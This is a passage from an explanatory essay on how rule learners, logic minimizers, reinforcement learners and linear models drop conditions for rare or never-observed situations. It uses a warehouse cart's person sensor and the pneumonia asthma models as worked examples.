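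A table with many inputs is too large for ESPRESSO, so MACCHIATO first selects a few inputs by their influence. An input's influence is the probability that flipping it alone changes the correct answer. The algorithm estimates this from pairs of recorded rows that differ only in that input. It then builds a smaller table over the selected inputs, fills each cell by majority vote, and passes the table to ESPRESSO with tied and unobserved cells marked as don't-cares. Later stages repeat the process to correct the remaining errors.

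On the cart's four records, the estimated influence is 1 for A, because the answers differ within both available pairs, and 0 for B, because the answers match within both pairs. C has no pairs, so the algorithm sets its estimated influence to 0. Ghoukasian and Kratsios call this "only an algorithmic convention" and warn that the true influence may not be zero. But the algorithm selects only inputs with an estimate above a threshold, which was zero in the experiments, so it never passes C to ESPRESSO.

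The true influence of C could be very high. If the path was clear in 90% of the training situations, a person in the area would have changed the correct answer in all of those, so C has an influence of 0.9 even though nobody ever entered. Influence is a better definition here than John and colleagues' strong relevance, which ignores combinations with probability zero. The estimate loses that advantage because it requires data from both rows of a pair.

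The paper proves two kinds of guarantee. One is that the network and the formula agree on every yes/no input, including those missing from the training data, so an engineer can read the formula and know what the cart will do when somebody walks in. Ghoukasian and Kratsios acknowledge that the formula may still be wrong.

The other guarantee limits the error over the whole truth table. It covers a variant that uses fresh data at each of at most m stages. If the influence estimates are good enough and each stage's remaining error depends on only a few inputs (at most log₂ n of the n inputs), then with probability close to 1 − δ the error is at most a constant times

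√(m(n + log(m/δ)) / T)

where T is the number of training rows. The main theorem assumes that those rows are a uniform random sample, so that each input is "yes" about half the time. The locked warehouse violates this completely. The paper also extends its analysis to other distributions, but an average over the warehouse's own distribution would give situations with a person no weight.

Even with uniform sampling, the bound limits how many rows are wrong but not which ones. A table with 20 inputs has about a million rows, so an error rate of 0.1% leaves about 1,000 wrong, and all of them could be rows with a person in the area.

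### Unreachable states in digital hardware

Circuit designers have met a version of this problem in state machines, circuits that move through a fixed set of states and store the current one as bits. Suppose the cart's motor controller has three states: 00 for idle, 01 for driving and 10 for braking. The motor should run only in state 01. The pattern 11 is unused, so a minimizer can treat it as a don't-care and shorten "first bit off and second bit on" to "second bit on". If something flips the second bit while the cart is braking, the state becomes 11 and the motor starts.

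Radiation can flip a bit in this way. NASA Tech Briefs' *Fault-Tolerant Coding for State Machines* (2008) warns that such a flip in a state register can put the machine into a wrong state or make it hang. Mobility Engineering's *Automating Radiation Effects Mitigation with FPGA Synthesis* describes the same three-state arrangement. By default, most synthesis tools, which turn a designer's description into a circuit, treat the unused state as unreachable and optimize it away. A single flipped bit can then lock up the circuit.

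A designer can try to fix this by specifying the missing row, for example with a clause that sends any other state to "braking", but by default the synthesis tool turns that row back into a don't-care. Intel (2021) explains in the user guide for its Quartus Prime software that synthesis tools remove the logic for a default state if normal operation can't reach it, and that they also remove any signal that would report an illegal state.

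Designers can switch on a "safe state machine" setting instead. Intel's version adds logic that detects illegal states and forces the machine into its reset state. It still ignores the designer's recovery clause, and it doesn't protect registers outside the state machine. AMD's *Vivado Design Suite User Guide* (2023) describes a similar setting, with an option that uses a redundant encoding to correct a single flipped bit.

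For critical machines, the NASA Office of Logic Design's *Design Guidelines and Criteria for Space Flight Digital Electronics* tells engineers to check the results of such settings by analyzing all 2ⁿ patterns of the n state bits and examining the generated circuit, because "safe" versions have sometimes had timing problems or far too many gates. *Understanding Tool Synthesis Behavior and Safe Finite State Machine Design* (2021), which examined the default behavior of three tools, likewise says that engineers must check after optimization that their protections still work.

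An attacker can also flip bits on purpose. One defense is to choose state codes that differ in several bits, so that a single flip can't turn one valid state into another. *SYNFI* (2022) ran a synthesis tool with aggressive settings on an encryption controller that had this defense, and concluded that optimizations such as minimizing a circuit's area could have "fatal security implications".

These sources are mostly tool documentation and engineering guidance, so they are better evidence of how the failure happens than of how often it does. They also come from a field with a stricter standard of evidence than most machine learning. *PROMISE* (Xu, Cortadella and Josipović, 2025) describes a program that removes redundant logic from circuits. The program uses recorded runs to find combinations of bits that may never occur, checks whether each can be proved impossible in all reachable states,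 and changes the circuit only if the proof succeeds. In one example, a relation among three bits holds in cycles 0 to 5 of a simulation and fails in cycle 6. A program that relied only on the first six cycles would have removed logic that the circuit needs.

Such a proof still assumes that the circuit works as designed, and a flipped bit breaks that assumption. For the cart, "nobody is ever in the guarded area" has much weaker support because it was only observed in training, like the relation that failed in cycle 6.

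### Is the shortest formula a good guess?

A defender of minimization could reply that every learner has to guess about unseen rows, and that short formulas are the best guesses available. Good evidence supports this in general. Gherardi and Rotondo measured the complexity of logical rules by the number of terms in the shortest formula, and found that rules from gene regulation, processor circuits and theorems of propositional logic were much simpler than random rules. If real rules tend to be simple, a learner that prefers simple rules has an advantage.

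The experiments of Ghoukasian and Kratsios test this more directly. As a comparison for their own method, they gave ESPRESSO a whole partial table at once, with all unseen rows as don't-cares. The correct answers were random functions of a few relevant inputs, so guessing would be right about half the time. The fourth column of this table divides the number of training rows by the number of possible combinations of the relevant inputs:

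| Relevant inputs | All inputs | Training rows | Training rows per relevant combination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 1,000 | 15.6 | 100% |
| 8 | 23 | 4,000 | 15.6 | 100% |
| 8 | 12 | 1,000 | 3.9 | 96.5% |
| 8 | 15 | 1,000 | 3.9 | 83.9% |
| 8 | 15 | 500 | 2.0 | 65.1% |
| 15 | 20 | 32,768 | 1.0 | 57.1% |

With 23 inputs, ESPRESSO had fewer than one in 2,000 of the 8.4 million rows and made no errors on the test rows. But there were on average 15.6 training rows for each combination of the relevant inputs, so practically every such combination appeared in training. An unseen row then differed from some training row only in irrelevant inputs, and the minimizer had to identify which inputs those were. With fewer training rows per combination, accuracy fell toward guessing.

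This is good support for dropping B but not for dropping C, because the relevant combinations with a person in the area never came up.

The finding that real rules are simple also doesn't favor "stop if A" over "stop if A or C", since both are simple. There are 16 ways to fill in the cart's four missing rows. Two give one-term formulas, ten give two-term formulas, including the correct rule, and four give three-term formulas. One of the two one-term formulas, "stop if A and not C", makes the cart go whenever a person is present. The ranking also depends on whether the formula describes when to stop or when to go. If it describes when to go, the correct rule needs only one term, "not A and not C".

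Suppose simplicity is nevertheless strong evidence, and makes it 90% likely that a person in the area is no reason to stop. With the earlier numbers, going is worth 10 if that is true and −90 if it isn't, for an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, while waiting is worth 8. The cart should wait unless it is at least 98% likely that C doesn't matter, and a preference for short formulas can't justify that much confidence about rows nobody has seen.

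## Rule learning: dropping conditions that apply to few cases

A logic minimizer has to reproduce every row whose output someone specified, so a single record of a person in the guarded area can be enough to keep C. Programs that learn rules or decision trees from examples usually allow a few wrong answers on the training data if that makes the rules or tree simpler, because some of the examples are probably errors or coincidences.

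A decision tree checks one condition at a time. The cart's tree might first check whether the path is blocked and then, if it is clear, whether a person is in the guarded area. Each route through the tree ends in a decision, called a leaf, and is equivalent to a rule, such as "if the path is clear and a person is in the area, stop". Simplifying the tree means removing checks, and the check on C is an obvious candidate if it rarely changes the decision.

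### How a tree loses a branch

Many learners set a minimum leaf size, which prevents them from adding a question that would split off too few training examples. In C4.5, a popular tree-building program, the default minimum is two. Suppose a person is in the area once in 10,000 situations. A training set of 10,000 then contains one such situation on average and has a 74% chance of containing fewer than two, so C4.5 usually couldn't add the question about C even if every recorded answer was correct.

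Reduced-error pruning lets the tree grow first and cuts it back afterwards. The learner sets aside some labeled examples as a validation set. For each branch, it measures the tree's accuracy on those examples with the branch in place, and again with a single answer instead. If the simpler tree does at least as well, the branch goes. With 1,000 validation examples, the chance that none of them includes a person is

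0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905

About 90% of the time, cutting the branch that tests C does not measurably hurt performance on the validation set. Lowering that chance to 5% would take a validation set of about 30,000 examples.

Rule learners often use a coverage filter, which discards any rule that applies to less than a set fraction of situations. If the threshold is 1% and a person is in the area in only 0.01% of situations, the filter discards the rule "if a person is in the area, stop", however accurate it is.

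### Rare cases and small disjuncts

A small disjunct is a rule or leaf that correctly classifies only a few training examples. (Rules are called disjuncts because they are joined by "or".) Holte, Acker and Porter drew attention to these in 1989. Small disjuncts are wrong much more often than large ones, which is one reason to consider deleting them all.

*A Quantitative Study of Small Disjuncts* (Weiss and Hirsh) cites Holte, Acker and Porter for the point that a learner can't eliminate all small disjuncts and still be highly accurate. Each small disjunct covers only a few examples, but *Learning with Rare Cases and Small Disjuncts* (Weiss, 1995) points out that together they can cover a significant share, for example 20%. A safety engineer has a stronger objection than lost accuracy, because a small disjunct can be indispensable even if it covers almost no examples.

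Holte and colleagues also tried a compromise, in which large disjuncts stay as general as possible while small ones keep as many conditions as possible. According to Weiss and Hirsh, such efforts brought marginal improvements at best.

Weiss distinguishes small disjuncts from rare cases. A rare case is a kind of situation that seldom occurs, whereas a small disjunct is part of what a program has learned. A person in the guarded area is a rare case whether or not the cart has a rule for it.

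Weiss also explains how measurement errors can make common cases look like rare ones and outnumber the genuine rare cases. Suppose the pattern 11111 is 100 times as common as 01111, and the two have different correct answers. If 2% of the readings are wrong, about two copies of 11111 will look like 01111 for every genuine 01111, and the learner will pick the wrong answer for the rare pattern.

The same thing can happen to the cart. Say the person sensor gives a false alarm once in 1,000 situations, and a person is actually there once in 10,000. In 10,000 records with a clear path, C is "yes" about 11 times, and in ten of those the right answer is "go". A learner that follows the majority will learn that the cart should go when the sensor reports a person.

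Wrong labels also do more harm in small groups. If 40% of the labels are flipped, most of the labels will be wrong in about 17% of groups of ten examples, but in almost no groups of 1,000.

Weiss tested the effect of faulty readings on artificial data with five yes/no features, where the right answer depended on whether the number of "yes" values was odd or even. In one version, all 32 combinations were equally common. In the other, the two most common combinations each occurred 16 times as often as any of the 16 rarest. Each reading was wrong 5% of the time, in training and in testing.

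In the uneven version, the error rate was 15.5% for the most common combinations and 36.0% for the rarest. Even a perfect rule gets about 20% of cases wrong when its inputs are this unreliable. The rate for the common combinations was lower than that, probably because the tree had given similar rare combinations the same answers as the common ones. A slightly misread common case then still got the right answer, but more of the rare cases got the wrong one.

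The overall error rate was 21.1% when some combinations were rarer than others, compared with 20.1% when all were equally common. With 10% of the readings wrong, the uneven version had the lower error rate, 32.3% against 35.8%. Anyone watching only the overall rate would have missed what was happening to the rare cases. Even the rarest combinations each made up about 1% of the data, 100 times the frequency of the person in the example.

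### What pruning does to the errors

Earlier studies of small disjuncts had used one or two datasets each. Weiss and Hirsh used 30, and introduced a measure called error concentration. They went through the learned rules from smallest to largest, tracking the cumulative share of all errors and of all correct answers. Error concentration is 100 if the smallest rules account for all the errors and none of the correct answers, 0 if rule size makes no difference, and negative if the large rules make more than their share of the errors.

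In the Vote dataset, leaves with at most four training examples produced 5.1% of the correct answers and 73% of the errors, and the error concentration was 84.8. Across all 30 datasets, error concentration averaged 47.1 without pruning and 33.5 with it. Pruning also reduced C4.5's average error rate from 18.4% to 17.5%.

That looks like a modest success, but part of the drop in error concentration comes from large rules getting worse. When pruning removes a small rule, its examples don't disappear. A larger rule takes them over, and often gets them wrong. Weiss, in *The Impact of Small Disjuncts on Classifier Learning*, measured this by letting C4.5 answer only when one of its largest rules applied:

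| Share of training examples covered by the rules in use | Error rate without pruning | Error rate with pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.7% | 11.6% |
| 30% | 9.7% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 13.4% | 14.2% |
| 100% | 18.4% | 17.5% |

Pruning helped only when the rules in use covered more than 80% of the training examples. This matters for safety because engineers have most reason to trust the largest rules. Before pruning, the cart's largest rule might be "if the path is clear and nobody is in the area, go", which is always right. After pruning, it is "if the path is clear, go", which is wrong once in 10,000 times, and that error could hurt someone.

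Weiss also calculated that the average error rate would fall to 15.2% if a learner's smallest rules, covering 10% of the training examples, were as accurate as the rest. Pruning achieves less than a third of that improvement.

The pattern persists with more data. With nine times as many training examples, the average error rate fell from 23.4% to 18.4%, but error concentration rose in 27 of the 30 datasets. Learning systems learn the common cases first, and a growing share of the remaining errors comes from small rules.

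There is still a good argument for pruning, because a learner can't distinguish a real exception from a mistake when a leaf rests on one example. When Weiss put wrong labels into the training data, unpruned trees grew many extra leaves to fit them. Pruning removed nearly all of these leaves and kept the error rate much lower.

However, these experiments count every error equally, while some of the cart's errors are far worse than others. With the earlier rewards, the cart should wait if the chance of a person is above 2%, so a small rule that stops the cart would be worth keeping even if it was wrong 97% of the time. The unreliable person sensor in the example above is right more often than that, with one real alarm in every 11.

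### XCS, where general rules reproduce more

Decision trees are usually pruned after they have grown, whereas XCS, a reinforcement learner that Stewart Wilson introduced in 1995, favors general rules throughout training. *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014) traces XCS's development from earlier systems that also combined trial and error with simulated evolution.

An XCS rule has a condition, an action and a predicted reward. The condition is a string of 0s, 1s and #s, where "#" means "ignore this bit". With the cart's inputs in the order A, B, C, the rule "0#0 → go" applies when the path is clear and nobody is in the area, with or without a load. The rule "0## → go" also ignores the person sensor.

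At each step, XCS finds the rules that match the situation and chooses one of the actions they specify. The matching rules that specify this action form the action set. After the reward arrives, XCS updates the predicted reward of each rule in the set and a running average of that rule's prediction error. A rule's fitness depends on how accurate its predictions are, not on how much reward it brings, so a rule that reliably predicts a reward of zero can have high fitness.

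From time to time, XCS picks two fit parents from the current action set, copies them with some mutation and mixing, and deletes two rules from the whole population to make room. This favors general rules. Suppose "000 → go" and "0#0 → go" are equally accurate, and the cart has a load half the time. The second rule is in twice as many action sets, so it has about twice as many chances to reproduce. Over time it displaces the first, which is the right outcome for B.

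Subsumption removes specific rules more directly. If a new rule is a special case of a parent that is accurate and has enough experience, XCS discards the new rule and counts one more copy of the parent. Some versions also subsume existing rules in the action set.

When a feature never varied in training, subsumption is the main reason XCS drops conditions on it. If the guarded area was locked during training, "0#0 → go" and "0## → go" matched exactly the same situations, so neither had more chances to reproduce. But "0##" is formally more general and its predictions were perfect, so XCS will discard "0#0" whenever it appears as offspring.

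If people did sometimes enter the area, "0## → go" was sometimes wrong, and XCS has a chance to find this out.

### How rare can an exception be?

Orriols-Puig and Bernadó-Mansilla, in *Mining Imbalanced Data with Learning Classifier Systems*, worked out when XCS can recognize such a rule as over-general. Say a correct action earns R and a wrong one earns nothing. The rule meets r ordinary cases for each exception, so it is right with probability P = r / (1 + r), and its prediction should settle at P·R. This is too low by R − P·R when the rule is right, and too high by P·R when it is wrong. The average error is therefore

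ε = P(R − P·R) + (1 − P)P·R = 2R·P(1 − P) = 2R·r / (1 + r)²

XCS treats a rule as accurate if its error is below a threshold ε₀. When r is large, the error is close to 2R/r, so XCS can recognize the rule as over-general only up to about

r = 2R / ε₀

At the standard settings, R is 1,000 and ε₀ is 1, which gives a bound of 2,000 ordinary cases per exception. If a person is in the area once in 1,000 situations, "0## → go" has an error of about 2, and XCS classifies it as inaccurate. If a person is there once in 10,000 situations, the error is about 0.2, and XCS classifies the rule as accurate despite having data on the exceptions.

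In experiments, XCS failed long before this bound. Orriols-Puig and Bernadó-Mansilla used an 11-bit puzzle in which three of the bits point to one of the other eight, and the right answer is the value of that bit. They made cases with the answer 1 increasingly rare. XCS learned the rare class perfectly at ratios up to 32 to 1, though at 32 to 1 it needed two million steps. At 64 to 1, it got less than 20% of the rare class right. At higher ratios, it always answered 0.

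One reason is that XCS gives recent rewards more weight in its estimates. With the usual learning rate of 0.2, each new result replaces a fifth of the old estimate. A single exception raises the error estimate of a rule like "0## → go" to 160, but the estimate falls below 1 again after only about 33 ordinary cases. If there are 128 ordinary cases between exceptions, XCS treats the rule as accurate about three quarters of the time, although the rule's long-run average error is about 15. In one run at this ratio, two rules consisting entirely of #s, one for each answer, made up over 90% of the population.

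The other reason is that rules reproduce only when their situation comes up. Butz, Goldberg and colleagues modeled how many rules XCS keeps for a type of situation with frequency q in *Problem Solution Sustenance in XCS*. In their model, the number follows a binomial distribution, so a population of N rules has a (1 − q)^N chance of containing none for that situation. With the 800 rules used in the puzzle experiments and a frequency of one in 10,000, XCS would have no rule for the rare situation about 92% of the time. It would need about 30,000 rules to reduce this to 5%.

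XCS can fill gaps in its rule set by creating a new rule when the existing ones don't recommend enough different actions for the current situation. But over-general rules match every situation, so if one recommends "go" and another recommends "stop", XCS doesn't create a new rule.

### Changing the settings or the rewards

Defenders of XCS can attribute these failures to poor settings rather than to the method itself. Orriols-Puig and Bernadó-Mansilla reduced the learning rate in proportion to the imbalance, so that the system would retain exceptions for longer. They also made rules in common situations reproduce less often. With these changes, XCS solved the puzzle at 256 to 1, though not at 512 to 1. *Facetwise analysis of XCS for problems with class imbalances* (Orriols-Puig, Bernadó-Mansilla and colleagues, 2009) later identified five elements that need to be right in XCS, and reported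 that a properly configured system solved highly unbalanced problems that XCS had previously failed to solve.

This is a good reply if someone knows how rare the exceptions are. When nobody does, Orriols-Puig and Bernadó-Mansilla propose a version that estimates the ratio from the experience of its over-general rules and adjusts itself. This version also handled a ratio of 256 to 1. But it adjusts only if the estimated ratio is below 2R/ε₀, because it treats anything rarer as noise. At the standard settings, a person who appears once in 10,000 situations would count as noise.

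On 25 real classification tasks, the self-adjusting version of XCS was competitive overall with three well-known methods, but its results varied a lot on the most unbalanced tasks. The score was the accuracy on the common class multiplied by the accuracy on the rare one. On a task with 23 common cases for each rare one, XCS scored 20% and C4.5 scored 80%. On another, with a ratio of 15 to 1, XCS scored 59% and C4.5 scored 34%. All four methods scored zero on a third task, with a ratio of 12 to 1.

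Another approach is to make errors on the rare class count for more. John Holmes did this in EpiCS, a related system for epidemiological data, by giving different amounts of reinforcement to different classes. The derivation above shows why it can work. If a wrong action costs K instead of earning nothing, the gap between a good and a bad outcome becomes R + K, and the bound becomes

r = 2(R + K) / ε₀

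With a penalty of 99,000 for driving at a person, the bound rises from 2,000 to 200,000. If a person appeared in one of every 10,000 situations, "0## → go" would have an average error of about 20, well above the threshold.

Lowering ε₀ to 0.01 would raise the bound by the same amount, but XCS would also reject good general rules because of small, harmless variations in their rewards. A larger penalty for one kind of mistake doesn't have this side effect. XCS would still need a lower learning rate and enough rules, because exceptions would be just as rare.

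Reweighting by class can also fail. Orriols-Puig and Bernadó-Mansilla note that a dataset with equally common classes can still contain rare situations. The cart's data may include thousands of "stop" examples, nearly all of them with a blocked path. Copying the "stop" examples until they are as common as "go" would mostly add blocked paths, and examples with people would still be a tiny fraction of the data. The extra weight has to go to situations in which only C requires a stop, so someone has to suspect that C matters before assigning it.

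### Using a policy's own rules to test it

Rules can also help show what a trained neural network has failed to learn. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) presents LEGIBLE, a method that extracts rules from a policy, extends them to similar situations, and forces the policy to follow them. If the policy earns more reward when forced to follow the rules, the original policy had a weakness.

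The method first records 600 episodes of the policy running. A rule learner then looks for conditions under which the policy takes or avoids an action, preferring features that seem to influence the policy's decisions. In the video game Pac-Man, one rule was "don't go north if there is a wall to the north".

Next, developers use their own knowledge to specify how a decision should change when the situation changes, which software testers call a metamorphic relation. In Pac-Man, rotating the situation by 90 degrees should rotate the correct move by 90 degrees, so the rule about the north wall also yields rules for the east, south and west walls. A policy that has learned to avoid walls in one direction may not have learned to avoid them in the others.

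Tappler and colleagues tested policies in six Pac-Man levels and five simulated driving tasks. They counted a rule set as revealing a weakness if enforcing it raised the reward by a statistically significant amount. In Pac-Man, 8% to 16% of the rule sets revealed a weakness, compared with at most 4% for randomly generated rules and 2% for random changes to the policy's actions.

The driving results were less clear. Between 5% and 16% of the rule sets revealed weaknesses, but random rules did better in three of the five tasks. The significance threshold was 0.05, so a rule set with no real effect could pass up to 5% of the time.

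The repair, which combined the helpful rule sets, raised the average reward by 20% to 52% in the Pac-Man levels, where doubling the training time changed little. In one highway task, it raised the reward from 48.1 to 193.8, compared with 74.3 after the longer training. The smallest gain was at a simulated intersection, where the reward rose from 11.5 to 12.7.

This method also has a coverage filter, which discards any extracted rule that applies in less than 1% of situations. But the filter runs before the generalization step, so a common rule can still lead to a rare one. Suppose the cart's policy has learned "stop if the path is blocked" and an engineer adds the relation "treat a person in the area like a blocked path". The method would then produce "stop if a person is in the area", even if the policy gave no weight to C.

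The method would still keep the rule only if it raised the reward, and the researchers ran 250 test episodes per rule set in Pac-Man and 100 in the driving tasks. If a person enters the area in one episode out of 10,000, there is a 98% chance that this happens in none of 250 episodes. Enforcing the rule would then not change the reward, so the method would leave it out of the repaired policy.

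## Features that never varied in training

If people enter the guarded area once in 10,000 situations, a large enough training set will include a few of them. But C is 0 in every record if the area stays locked, no matter how large the training set is. The learner has no evidence about how C should affect the cart, so the cart's reaction to a person depends on details of the software that have nothing to do with people.

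### What happens to the weight

The cart that stops when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds 0.5 uses a linear model. With an intercept b, a number that the model adds in every situation, the sum is

score = b + w_A·A + w_B·B + w_C·C

Training pushes the score toward 1 for "stop" records and 0 for "go" records. In the locked warehouse, b = 0, w_A = 1 and w_B = 0 fit every record perfectly. The remaining weight, w_C, is always multiplied by zero, so the values −5, 0 and 5 fit equally well, and statisticians would say that the data do not identify w_C.

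Most learners of this kind use gradient descent, which changes each weight in small steps that reduce the average squared error. The size of each step depends on the gradient, which for w_C is

(2/n) · Σ (scoreᵢ − yᵢ) · Cᵢ

where y is the right answer and the sum runs over the n records. Every Cᵢ is zero, so the gradient is zero and w_C keeps its starting value. A million more records would add a million zeros to the sum.

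If w_C started at 0, the cart will not respond to a person. But software often starts weights at random values, which makes the response arbitrary. If the starting value comes from a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, there is a 16% chance that w_C is above 0.5 and the cart stops for people by luck. There is a 68% chance that a person makes no difference to its decisions. In the remaining 16% of cases, w_C is below −0.5, and a person in the area cancels out the effect of a blocked path on the cart's decision, so the cart drives into the obstruction.

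Reversing the sensor's coding changes the result. Let E be 1 when the area is empty, as it always was in training, and let the model score going instead of stopping. The score on a clear path has to be 1, so training makes b + w_E equal to 1. Because E is always 1, the data don't determine how this total is split between the intercept b and the weight w_E. Both have the same gradient at every step, so the difference between them never changes. When a person walks in, E drops to 0 and the score is just b. The cart drives on if b is above 0.5, which happens whenever b started out larger than w_E. With random starting values, this happens about half the time.

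Two common practices make the system ignore the feature instead of responding to it arbitrarily. One is regularization, which adds a penalty for large weights, such as λ·w². The gradient of this penalty is the only one acting on w_C. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ at 0.01, each step removes 0.2% of the weight, so almost none is left after 5,000 steps. (In the version with E, the penalty usually exempts the intercept, so w_E shrinks to 0, b grows to 1, and the cart always goes.) The other is a zero-variance filter, run before training, which deletes every input that has only one value.

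A cart that reacts to people at random is easier to detect than one that ignores them, even though ignoring them may seem better. If an engineer trains ten carts from different starting values and simulates a person in the area, the carts will probably respond differently, which warns the engineer of a problem. With regularization or a filter, all ten will go, but the matching results are no evidence that going is safe.

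### What an absence of cases can show

An engineer might reply that if nobody entered the area in thousands of situations, people must be too rare to matter. The data do support a limit on how often people appear. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that n independent cases all miss an event of frequency p, to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

If 5,000 independent situations include no people, the 95% upper bound on how often people appear is 0.06%. This bound is weak because it still allows 60 encounters with people a day in a warehouse with 100 carts that each meet 1,000 situations a day. An event with a frequency of one in 10,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing in 5,000 situations.

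The records also have to be independent. If someone kept the area locked throughout a ten-day training period, all 5,000 records reflect that one decision, and they are no evidence of how often people will appear once the area is unlocked.

A cart with a working sensor needs a rule for what to do when C is 1. Even a perfect estimate of the frequency would not supply that rule, and no training cases bear on it.

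### A backup that never had to work

When two features always match in training, their difference never varies. Suppose a cart works in an open area where people do walk in, and it has a main person sensor C₁ and a backup C₂. Neither sensor failed during training, so C₁ − C₂ was 0 in every record. The data can determine the sum of the two weights but not how to divide it between them.

If the weights total 1 and both started at zero, each ends up at 0.5. When the main sensor fails and a person is in the area, the backup adds 0.5 to the score, which is not enough to exceed the threshold, so the cart drives on. A feature selector may delete the backup entirely.

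Jong and Stone's procedure, for instance, tests variables one at a time, then tests larger sets if the individual variables seem irrelevant. This would prevent a learner from dropping both sensors, but it could still drop either one, since each is irrelevant given the other.

When a cart's two sensors always agree in training, it can fit the data equally well by relying on one or both. Relying on one defeats the purpose of having two. If each sensor misses one person in 1,000 and they fail independently, both miss the same person once in a million times. A cart that has learned to rely on one sensor misses one person in 1,000. An engineer can easily produce training records in which the sensors disagree by switching off one at a time. The same ambiguity can lead learners to rely on spurious features, which match the right answer only in training.

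### The pneumonia models

The best-known real case of this kind comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a project based at the University of Pittsburgh tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes data on 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, with 46 variables per patient. About 11% died.

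One of the methods, a rule learner, produced a rule from one of the project's datasets that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls taking the rule to the project's doctors, who consider asthma a serious risk factor. They thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner, and hospitals usually admitted them at once, often directly to intensive care. This worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A program that used the rule to decide on admissions might have sent them home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

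The learner had not ignored asthma. Asthma was one of the 46 variables, it varied, and the learner used it. What the data lacked was treatment, in two respects. Whether the patient was in hospital or at home had the same value for everyone, because the database contained only hospital patients. How quickly and intensively the staff treated each patient did vary, but none of the 46 variables recorded it. They cover medical history, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and the closest any of them comes to treatment is whether the patient arrived through the emergency room. The models therefore estimated

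P(death | findings, treated in hospital)

while the decision also depended on

P(death | findings, treated at home)

for which there was not a single case. The missing variable also means that nobody can check the doctors' explanation against this dataset, plausible as it is.

The project's researchers knew about the gap. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) states that any model learned from these data assumes that patients with a very low death rate in hospital would not die more often at home. The researchers planned to test this assumption on a second dataset that included patients treated at home.

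Their study also shows that giving dangerous errors more weight, which helps when a hazard is rare, does not help here. They increased the penalty for wrongly calling a patient low-risk until only 1% of the low-risk group died, the level the clinicians wanted. With that error weighted 30 times as heavily as the opposite error, the rules put 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients in the low-risk group, and 15 of them died. Overall accuracy fell from 89.9% to 44.6%, which the researchers accepted for the sake of safety. But all 1,521 had been in hospital, so the 1% was the death rate with hospital care.

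Test scores couldn't reveal the problem either, because the test patients came from the same hospitals. Cooper and colleagues had eight methods each pick out a given share of the patients as likely survivors, and the error rates were all within one percentage point of each other.

### Why the neural network stayed out of the clinic

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the project's most accurate models. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. The team still decided against using the networks on patients.

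The researchers could have fixed the asthma problem alone, for example by retraining the network without the asthma patients. But the network had surely learned the same pattern as the rule learner, and it might have learned others that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues suggest pregnancy as an example, since pregnant women with pneumonia may also get aggressive treatment. The team chose logistic regression instead of the network. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but its asthma weight was visible, and anyone could change it from negative to positive or zero.

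Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with a more flexible kind of readable model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and for a few pairs of features:

risk score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

An expert can look at each curve on its own. On this task, the model's readability did not reduce its accuracy. With 56 terms, it had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, which is much less readable, and 0.843 for logistic regression.

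The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, two patterns the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, but recommend further investigation before editing those terms.

An expert can easily delete a term from the model or redraw its curve. Deleting a term doesn't bias the overall predictions, because each term averages zero over the training patients. Choosing a new curve is harder. If asthma adds 1 to the risk score, a patient with a 10% risk of death moves to about 23%. Hospital records don't show whether the right amount to add for patients at home is 0.2, 1 or 2, so the expert has to rely on medical knowledge.

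Caruana warns that deleting the asthma variable before training doesn't solve the problem, because others among the 46 variables, such as wheezing, could take over part of the effect. Caruana recommends keeping such variables in the data and correcting the model after training. Whether a correction is needed depends on the use. An insurer that wants to forecast costs should keep the asthma pattern, because future asthma patients will presumably also get fast treatment.

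The readable model also revealed a gap in the heart rate data, which had looked complete. The recorded rate was 0 for 91% of patients, because the database used 0 for both "normal" and "not measured". No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The model's risk curve still covered that range, and Caruana and colleagues are unsure what risk it should predict there. If a hospital later connected a monitor that reported a healthy patient's actual rate of 70, the model would predict that patient's risk from a part of the curve with no data behind it.

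Model editing has limits as a safeguard. The researchers' second model, for hospital readmissions, had over 4,000 terms, too many for experts to examine carefully. They suggest sorting the terms by importance, but if importance means the effect on overall accuracy, a term that matters for very few patients will be near the bottom. Sorting by the largest effect on any one patient, which they also mention, would be safer. A readable model also reveals wrong patterns only in the features it has. A doctor could question the asthma curve, but the model had no curve for "treated at home", and someone had to know how hospitals treat asthma to realize that it was missing.

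### What a robust agent must have learned

To decide who can safely stay at home, a model has to predict what would happen if doctors changed the treatment. This requires a causal model, which specifies which variables influence which others and how strongly. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that any agent that performs well under a wide enough range of distribution shifts must have learned such a model, at least approximately.

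The theorem concerns an agent that receives a description of a change in its environment and responds with a policy. The changes are "local interventions", which set a variable to a fixed value or transform it without regard to the other variables, and random mixtures of these. Hiding one of the agent's inputs also counts as a change. Under the theorem, if the agent's policy is optimal after every such change, an observer can use its choices to reconstruct the full causal model of everything that affects its success.

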